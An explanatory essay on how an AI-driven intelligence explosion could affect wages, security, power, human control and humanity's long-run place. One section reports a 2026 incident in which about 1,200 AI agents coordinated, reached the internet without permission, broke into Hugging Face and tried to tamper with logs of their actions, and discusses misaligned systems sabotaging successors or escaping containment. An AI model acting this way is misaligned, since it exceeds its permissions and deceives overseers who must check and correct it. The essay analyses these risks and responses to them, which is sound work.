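Governments could also slow automation to protect wages. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, wages keep growing if a government starts slowing automation after about 14 years. The country loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all the output it could have had. If automation continued and the owners of the machines shared the proceeds, everyone could be much richer.

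Land and other natural resources are easier to tax because their owners can't move them abroad. Trammell and Patel point out that such a tax can't raise more than these resources earn, now at most about 5% of income, so it would do little to limit inequality. It could still do a lot to prevent poverty. If the economy grew tenfold with the same population and resources still earned 5% of income, dividing all the resource income equally would give each person half of today's average income.

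## Could people stay in control of so fast a change?

Sharing the gains from AI would require new laws and agreements, and an intelligence explosion might leave governments little time to make them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the discoveries, inventions and conflicts of 1925 to 2025 all happening in the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in late 1926, and an atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. Astronauts reach the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

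The speed would be a problem because people can't also think, argue and vote ten times as fast. If they could, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest picturing a century in which technology changes as much as it did in the real one, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Many institutions also keep fixed schedules. In 2020 the American drug regulator held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology moved ten times as fast, 15 days would bring as much change as five months do now, and a president's four-year term would bring as much as 40 years do now.

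AI advisers could help leaders understand events and decide faster. Society will also have more time than the exercise suggests if clinical trials and factories hold back most new technology. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some decisions can't wait for a superintelligent adviser. An agreement to share power, for example, may be possible only before anyone has gained that power. They don't claim that fast progress is worse than slow progress, since it would also bring cures and wealth sooner.

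### Attacks that speed up more than defences

An intelligence explosion could help attackers more than defenders. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time. The order of discoveries also matters, because models that can help design a pathogen might arrive before developers have good safeguards against misuse.

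In cybersecurity, attack and defence both consist largely of software, so AI could speed up both. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) describes a recent case in which AI systems had found critical flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure, and defenders around the world were trying to fix them before criminals could use them. Ball, who is OpenAI's head of strategic futures, expects other AI abilities to cause similar, overlapping emergencies.

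Defenders can fall behind attackers even when both have the same AI. Suppose attackers need 40 days to exploit a newly published flaw, while defenders need 10 days to write a fix and another 60 to install it everywhere. Attackers then have 30 days to strike. If AI writes the fix at once and cuts the attackers' preparation to one day, but installation still takes 60 days, attackers have 59 days to strike.

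There are good reasons to expect a slower change. AI could surpass people in mathematics or cybersecurity long before it did so in everything else. Even very capable systems would need time to run experiments and obtain special materials, which would delay people making weapons as well as people making vaccines. But such delays would hurt the defence more, because a vaccine has to be delivered to millions of people, while a contagious virus spreads on its own after infecting the first few.

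### When AI does the research unsupervised

As AI takes over its own development, people have fewer chances to notice mistakes, and those who no longer do the work gradually lose the skill to check it. AI systems could check each other, but nobody yet knows how to make this reliable. A *misaligned* system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might interfere with the training of its successors or break out of the environment built to contain it.

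Faster progress makes it harder for people to stay in control. In the earlier example of a fully automated loop, a year of progress at today's pace eventually takes about five weeks. By the end of a five-week safety review, the system under review would be as outdated as a year-old model is now.

AI agents have already escaped containment. In July 2026 OpenAI was running about 1,200 of its own AI agents on cybersecurity tests, isolated from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic.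 Most are not known to have caused real-world harm.

The break-in shows that large groups of agents can cooperate against their operator's intentions and get past its barriers. It is weaker evidence that AI would try to seize control of its own development, because these agents were working on tests of cybersecurity skills. AI could also speed up research into better oversight, but how much that would help depends on whether people could trust the systems doing the research, which would be just as hard to check.

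### How a small lead could become decisive

Courts, elections, rival companies and rival states can't check the power of a person or group that can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre them. Suppose one developer fully automates its research six months before its nearest rival, then makes progress ten times as fast as today. By the time the rival automates its own research, the leader is ahead by five years of progress at today's pace. At that pace, effective compute grows about fourfold in six months but about 760,000-fold in five years.

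Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn such a lead into military dominance, particularly in cyberspace, and that its rivals might attack first to prevent this. Within a country, people with secret access to the best systems could use them to win over key officials. In the longer run, a government that had automated its army and civil service would depend less on soldiers and officials who might refuse illegal orders.

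Better control over AI would not remove this danger. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) explains that an AI which reliably does what its operators want would give them unparalleled power, whatever their motives.

The main reason for doubt is that AI methods spread quickly. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that models anyone can download are about four months behind the best closed ones. But if progress were ten times faster, a four-month gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's rate. The true gap may already be larger, because companies use new systems internally before releasing them. But a lead in software does not directly provide factories, raw materials or soldiers. AI might also help defenders more than attackers in some fields, which would make conflict less likely.

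### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control even if no AI system rebelled and nobody seized power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this *gradual disempowerment* in *Position*. According to a short summary of the argument in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, institutions serve people mainly because people are useful to them. Governments have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, and companies have needed them as employees, which gave ordinary people some bargaining power. If AI did all this work, people would lose it as well as their wages.

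Culture could also change in ways that harm people. In the past, a society whose ideas harmed its own people became poorer and weaker, and often lost out to other societies. If machines did the work, such a society could stay rich and powerful while its people suffered. People's economic, political and cultural losses would then reinforce each other, since wealth buys political influence and culture affects what people demand from governments.

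Competition would add to the pressure to stop checking AI's decisions. If a person takes an hour to check a decision that AI makes in a second, an organisation that drops the check can act thousands of times faster. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that each skipped check also weakens an institution's ability to judge for itself. People would keep their votes and formal authority, but would eventually lack the expertise to challenge AI's decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects the first competition to come from teams of people and AI assistants, which could outperform people working alone even if the results no longer reflected human values. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a similar future in which "the models kind of accidentally take over the world" (The Washington Times, 2025).

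Tom Davidson of Forethought replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that this process would more likely leave a few people with most of the power than leave everyone powerless. He argues that people would still own the machines and could tax any income that AI systems earned. They would also be the main audience for culture, and could choose culture that was good for them. If truthful AI warned the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies that they were losing control, they could agree to prevent it. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

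This is little comfort to anyone outside the few dozen, and even they might own or command things in name only. The British government acts in the king's name, but the king decides almost none of its policies. However, English kings lost much of their power in a civil war and a revolution, so the example does not show that rulers lose control without noticing.

Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI reliably served human interests, since people are often selfish and incompetent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. Whether people could take decisions back matters a great deal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people delegate all the time but keep ways to change the goals and the rules. It defines disempowerment as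 permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

Davidson would leave most of the work on this problem until later, when people understand it better and have more capable AI to help. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the loss of control might be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority. Waiting is also riskier if AI accelerates, because a decline that would take 40 years at today's pace would take four at ten times that pace.

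The sociological objection is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out protest, conflict and changes of mind. He thinks expecting a technological singularity might itself cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives. There are already signs of a political backlash. In November 2026 Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, cited the Book of Genesis to argue that dominion over the Earth belongs to people, not to robots or AI agents. Resistance could well change the outcome, but it would have to come early, because strikes have little force once employers no longer need the workers.

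### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

That month, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will transfer authority to such systems, and in many cases should. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. Once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers, more people die if humans keep driving, and insisting on human control could also lead to deaths when the task is curing diseases or preventing disasters.

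Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but that society would need time to adapt. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

Executives at other companies objected to the idea of a transfer, without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Ball had already criticised what he calls the industry's "silent consensus" that AI will take over running companies and governments. He told a Harvard audience that people in the industry expect this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That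 AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting one such person, who works at a large AI laboratory. He said that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but he could see no alternative once superintelligence arrived.

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a post in which he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but said his view was mixed on letting it do tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026)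 reports that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

Amodei and his critics therefore take similar public positions on governance. It is harder to say where a task ends and governance begins. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Deciding who gets what is much closer to governing than driving a car is. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

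All the companies also have commercial reasons to reassure the public. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately fear that talk of handing over decisions will add to the backlash against AI.

### What governments could do

Amodei acknowledged that developers may need limits on how independently AI builds its successors. Others in the industry have asked for outside limits too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they can't safely slow down alone, because a company that slowed down would fall behind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Pachocki also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, which proposes several ways to respond. Leading companies have expertise that governments need, but they might also benefit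 from rules that are harder for smaller rivals to follow.

Mandatory reporting would be the least disruptive option. Companies would tell governments and independent auditors how much of their research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between human researchers, experiments and AI researchers. They would also report incidents with AI systems they use internally. Auditors could work inside the companies, as inspectors do at American nuclear power plants.

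California and New York passed laws on advanced AI in 2025, and the European Union published a code of practice. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which figures companies must report. A developer could therefore automate most of its research without outsiders knowing. Reporting the figures could reveal trade secrets, though, and would not by itself slow AI progress.

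Governments could go further and set what Chan and colleagues call a speed limit on the growth of AI's capabilities. A company might have to stop for safety checks after a certain amount of progress, or do automated research only on computers with no connection to the outside world. Governments could also prepare ways to pause particular research programs in data centres.

A speed limit would delay medical and other benefits, and it would be hard to enforce fairly. METR's estimates of how much progress at Anthropic had sped up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. If the limit were twice the old pace, a company could choose an analysis that put it below the limit, and a hostile regulator could choose one that put it above. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except one it favoured. Publishing the measure in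 advance and letting courts review decisions would reduce this risk, but court cases take time.

A country that slowed down alone could fall behind its rivals, so a lasting limit would probably need an international agreement that each side could verify. Satellites can find large data centres, but a software intelligence explosion would need no new buildings, so inspectors would have to know what the existing chips were doing. Few governments or companies would willingly reveal that. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop verification tools before they need them, and in the meantime to share information about incidents. They also want countries to make clear whether and how they would try to stop a rival from scaling up automated research. Stating this in advance could prevent misunderstandings, but a threat to attack a rival's data centres could also provoke a conflict.

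MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose spreading data centres and the most important parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many people. This would make it harder for one government or company to dominate, but wider access would give more people the means to cause harm. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that AI companies are pressing Washington with competing plans, some to spread powerful AI and others to contain it.

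In a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ball argued against acting early, saying that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". Voters notice a problem and politicians respond. This protects people from rules based on mistaken forecasts. It works well when a problem grows slowly, but badly if the technology changes completely while a legislature debates. As a compromise, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments prepare measures now and activate them only as evidence of danger appears.

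Governments could also try to act faster. They could write emergency plans, rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games, remove rules that needlessly hinder officials from using AI, and rely on AI to analyse evidence and draft policy. If they do this carelessly, they could cause the loss of human judgement that Kulveit and colleagues fear, and leave fewer officials in a position to refuse an unlawful order. Chan and colleagues therefore propose that the AI governments use should follow the law, and that other branches of government, civil society groups and citizens should have AI systems that can detect and challenge misuse of government AI.

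## What place could people have in the long run?

If people kept control of AI, they would still have to decide how to live with it. Writers have imagined people living at leisure, working alongside AI, merging with machines, giving way to them, or never building superintelligence.

### Life without needed work

The economist John Maynard Keynes imagined a life of leisure in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), at a time when many people thought rapid growth was over. He expected people in advanced countries to be four to eight times as rich within a century. Scarcity would then no longer be "the permanent problem of the human race". He thought people would still want some work for a long time, and suggested sharing out what remained in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

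Keynes correctly predicted that incomes would grow, but people have not gained the leisure he expected. The average income in Britain has risen more than fourfold since 1930, yet full-time employees there still work about 36 hours a week. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* attributes this to the way the gains were shared. Working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off received most of the gains from later productivity growth. Another possible reason comes from Keynes's own essay, which distinguishes the needs people have regardless of what their neighbours own from the wish to be ahead of their neighbours, which may have no limit.

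In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well. Human effort is then no longer needed for any practical purpose, a condition he calls "post-instrumental", and people can redesign human nature. He asks what would be left to live for, assuming that people would have the resources to live well.

### What would it cost to support everyone?

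The United States uses roughly 10 kilowatts of energy per person, including factories and transport. At that rate, eight billion people would use 80 trillion watts, about four times what the world uses now. That is less than a thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

The world could not easily afford this today. Ten kilowatts for a year is 88 megawatt-hours, which costs about $5,300 at $60 per megawatt-hour. Supplying eight billion people would cost $42 trillion a year, or about a third of annual world output. Solar farms built at today's spacing would cover nearly 10 million square kilometres, about the area of the United States. But if the economy grew tenfold, the same supply would cost less than 4% of output, even if electricity got no cheaper. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* goes further and suggests that everyone could have a life today's billionaires would envy.

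Such an economy would therefore have enough resources to support people. It is less certain that the people or machines controlling those resources would provide them. The 10 kilowatts that support one person could also run four of Nvidia's Rubin chips, so an owner who cared only about output would have another use for that power.

Rich societies don't always help people when they can afford to. In 1970 the United Nations set a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid, and in 2024 they gave about half of that. The people who would benefit from more aid can't vote in the countries that would pay for it. Pensioners in rich countries do much better, although most of them don't work. They can vote and have a legal right to their pensions.

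Mills reports that Elon Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives. People in that position might live very well, but they would depend on the superintelligence for it. They would be safer with votes, property or legal rights secured while others still needed their work.

### Advancing alongside AI

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes a future in which AI helps people defeat most diseases, lift billions out of poverty and strengthen democracy, possibly within five to ten years. People stay useful for a while by doing the parts of each job that AI can't yet do. Eventually AI becomes so cheap and so broadly capable that this stops working. Amodei thinks society will then need a new kind of economy, which nobody has yet envisioned well. A universal basic income might be a small part of it.

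The hopeful version depends more on politics than on technology. Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace by itself. He proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI, then share the benefits with countries that support the coalition. The plan would fail if an autocracy got ahead, or if the democracies turned their new tools of surveillance and propaganda on their own citizens.

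Amodei is more worried in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He shares the fear that ordinary people will lose political influence once the economy no longer needs their work. His remedies include progressive taxes and companies continuing to pay employees long after their work has lost its economic value. Anthropic's co-founders have all pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. That could help many people, but it depends on a few individuals keeping their word.

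Amodei also warns that people could agree to arrangements that harm them. He imagines an AI system that watches everything a person does and tells them exactly what to do and say. The person might have a "good" life by most measures but no freedom and no pride in having achieved anything.

### Merging with machines

Kurzweil thinks people should become part of the superintelligence. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he predicts that AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade, and that by 2045 people will be able to make themselves a million times more intelligent by connecting their brains to computers in the cloud. Publishers Weekly's piece on the book quotes a passage describing layers of "virtual neurons" that would extend the neocortex, the outer part of the brain. Kurzweil told Science Friday that the brain's limited size keeps people from getting smarter now. In a statement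 reproduced in EDRM's *Ray Kurzweil's New Book* (2024), he calls computers "an extension of us", which is why he does not expect a contest between people and machines.

By Kurzweil's own dates, however, people would live with machines more intelligent than themselves for about fifteen years before they could merge with them. The merger couldn't protect people during that time, and they would need the machines' help to achieve it. The technology could also fail to arrive. Nautilus objects that Kurzweil treats technological progress as a straight line, when its history is full of dead ends.

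Even a successful merger might not keep people useful. If a brain with a cloud connection thinks a million times as much as a brain alone, almost all the thinking happens in the cloud. An employer could rent the cloud part alone, unless the brain contributed something the machines lacked. People might still want the connection for their own sake, since it would let them understand and enjoy far more. They would then have to decide how much of themselves they were willing to change. The same review raises the question of who a person would be if part of their identity were stored in the cloud and could be restored to a new body after an accident.

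### An economy of copied minds

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines machines that are copies of people. Engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer. Hanson calls such a copy an "em", short for emulation. An employer could train one em for a job and then copy it a million times. Hanson expects ems to become cheap within perhaps a century and then to replace people in most jobs.

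Hanson bases his estimate of the speed of growth on history. In an article for Angle Journal (2015), he notes that the world economy began to grow over a hundred times faster when farming replaced foraging, and again when industry replaced farming. A third jump of that size would make the economy double every month or faster. At one doubling a month, it would grow almost 17 million times as large in two years. But two earlier jumps are very little evidence for a third, and such growth would soon reach the limits on energy and waste heat.

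The argument about wages is stronger. Suppose an em costs $1 an hour to run and earns $10. Its owner can make $9 an hour in profit by running another copy, and so can every competitor. They keep making copies until the wage falls to about $1, which is too little for a human to live on. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes this outcome, with most ems earning just enough to pay for the energy and hardware that keep them running.

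People could live on investments instead. In answers reprinted in Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild*, Hanson says they would need to buy assets beforehand. If $1,000 grew as fast as an economy that doubled monthly, it would be worth about $17 billion after two years. Such growth would not help anyone who started with nothing. The owners would also depend on vast numbers of much faster minds to keep respecting their property.

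Hanson tries to reassure readers by pointing out that wages near subsistence were normal for almost all humans until a few hundred years ago. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a review for Econlib (2016), thinks such attempts to calm fears backfire. In a companion Econlib piece (2016), he accepts the technology for the sake of argument but finds the reasoning that follows not very rigorous.

Ordinary AI has since made the scenario less likely as the first stage of a machine economy, because language models already do skilled work and were built without scanning a brain. The argument about copying also applies to language models. Copying would matter more morally if the workers were ems, because a faithful copy of a person might be able to suffer. Trillions of such minds could live at subsistence level in an enormously rich economy.

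### Machines as successors

Some writers would accept or even welcome a world that belonged to machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent robots humanity's "mind children" and thought people should give them every advantage and then bow out. Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error, has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist it. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the news site Vox, which defines this view as the belief that AI systems could become our moral superiors and that it would therefore be wrong to control them or even to align them with human values.

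Musk wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) says many readers took this to mean that AI should replace humanity. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying. Teslo has heard people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but does not think the view is common.

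The case for succession depends on machines being able to have experiences that matter. If they can't, replacing people with them would leave nobody to benefit from what the machines achieved. No accepted test can settle this, and a system trained on human writing could describe feelings even if it had none.

Even if machines became more valuable than people, that wouldn't mean people should disappear. Supporting everyone would take only a tiny share of the sunlight that machines could collect in space, and machines good enough to deserve the world could presumably spare that much.

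Torres objects that the debate over successionism draws attention away from a more common view. Many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by AI but still want transformed humans, with uploaded minds or machine parts, to replace the biological species. The future Kurzweil predicts could have this result, depending largely on whether people who refused to merge with machines could keep living as they were.

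### Declining to build superintelligence

People could also decide not to create machines that surpass them. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. Its introduction says that AI tools could bring unprecedented health and prosperity, and under the ban people could still use AI to look for new drugs, for example.

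Amodei calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the method for building it is simple, and that if one company didn't build it, another would do so almost as quickly. If democratic countries stopped, he argues, authoritarian ones would carry on, and he sees no way to persuade or force them to stop.

However, Amodei also proposes denying autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment to slow them down by a few years. If a few countries can slow their rivals by controlling the supply of chips, they could probably use that control to help enforce a ban. But they would also have to agree to be bound by the ban themselves, which is much harder.

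A ban would also get harder to enforce over time. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability would fall a thousandfold in just over six years. A project that now needs a huge data centre might then fit in an ordinary one. Banning some of the research would slow this down but require much closer supervision than counting chips.

### Would people still have a purpose?

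Amodei thinks a task isn't meaningless just because AI could do it better. Few people are the best in the world at anything, and most don't seem to mind. They play games, swim and talk to friends without producing anything of economic value. In a world with powerful AI, they could still spend years on a difficult project, and he expects most meaning to come from relationships. He thinks the hard part is for society to stop tying people's worth to what they earn.

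Bostrom sees a deeper problem, because AI could do many things that people do for each other. The Independent quotes his example of a machine so good at raising children that parents would slightly harm their child by doing it themselves. A parent's reason for spending time with a child would then conflict with the child's interests. Amodei's examples mostly avoid this problem, since nobody else is worse off when an amateur cyclist climbs a mountain slowly.

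According to Arena Magazine, Bostrom considers several other sources of purpose, such as honouring the traditions of earlier generations or making the universe more interesting. He also suggests that a friend could give someone a purpose by wanting something that only that person can provide. For example, if you want your brother to speak at your wedding, a machine can't replace him, even if it would give a better speech. The magazine objects that people able to redesign themselves would not keep the desires that evolution gave them, so today's sources of purpose might not suit them.

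Retirement gives some evidence about life without work. In 2014 the economists Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb reported that unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they had not been working before either. This suggests that unemployment hurts partly because people feel they ought to have a job, and that feeling might fade if nobody had one. The finding supports Amodei's view only up to a point, because retired people can look back on years of useful work and many still help to look after their families, while people in Bostrom's world might not be able to do either.

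### What people say they want

Americans mostly dislike the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a November poll of just over 2,000 adults by the research firm Blue Rose.

| Position | Share who hold it |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View a future run by AI negatively | 67% |
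| Reject a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Only 20% welcomed a world without work. Some of the rest may value work itself, while others may fear losing their pay or influence. Teslo thinks people sense that these futures would take away the bargaining power their work gives them. Americans also seem to want a share of the wealth. Landymore (2026) reports in *A Majority of Americans Now Support Seizing Wealth From AI Industry* that most Americans support making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund.

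The 58% who would stop AI with a button probably include many who would rather slow it down. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered respondents four choices in September. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Bull (2026) reports in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of respondents to an October poll thought AI was developing too fast.

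Opposition to superintelligence in particular is broader. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligence. In a poll by the organisers of the 2025 statement, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% backed the status quo, according to Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The organisers had a reason to choose a favourable question, but independent polls also show widespread unease.

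All these surveys cover only Americans, and most people have had little chance to think about life in such a world. Opinions could change if AI cured common diseases, or if it put many people out of work. For now, the public and the people closest to the technology seem to want different things. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's informal estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handing control of humanity's future to AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who might one day control the resources everyone else lived on.
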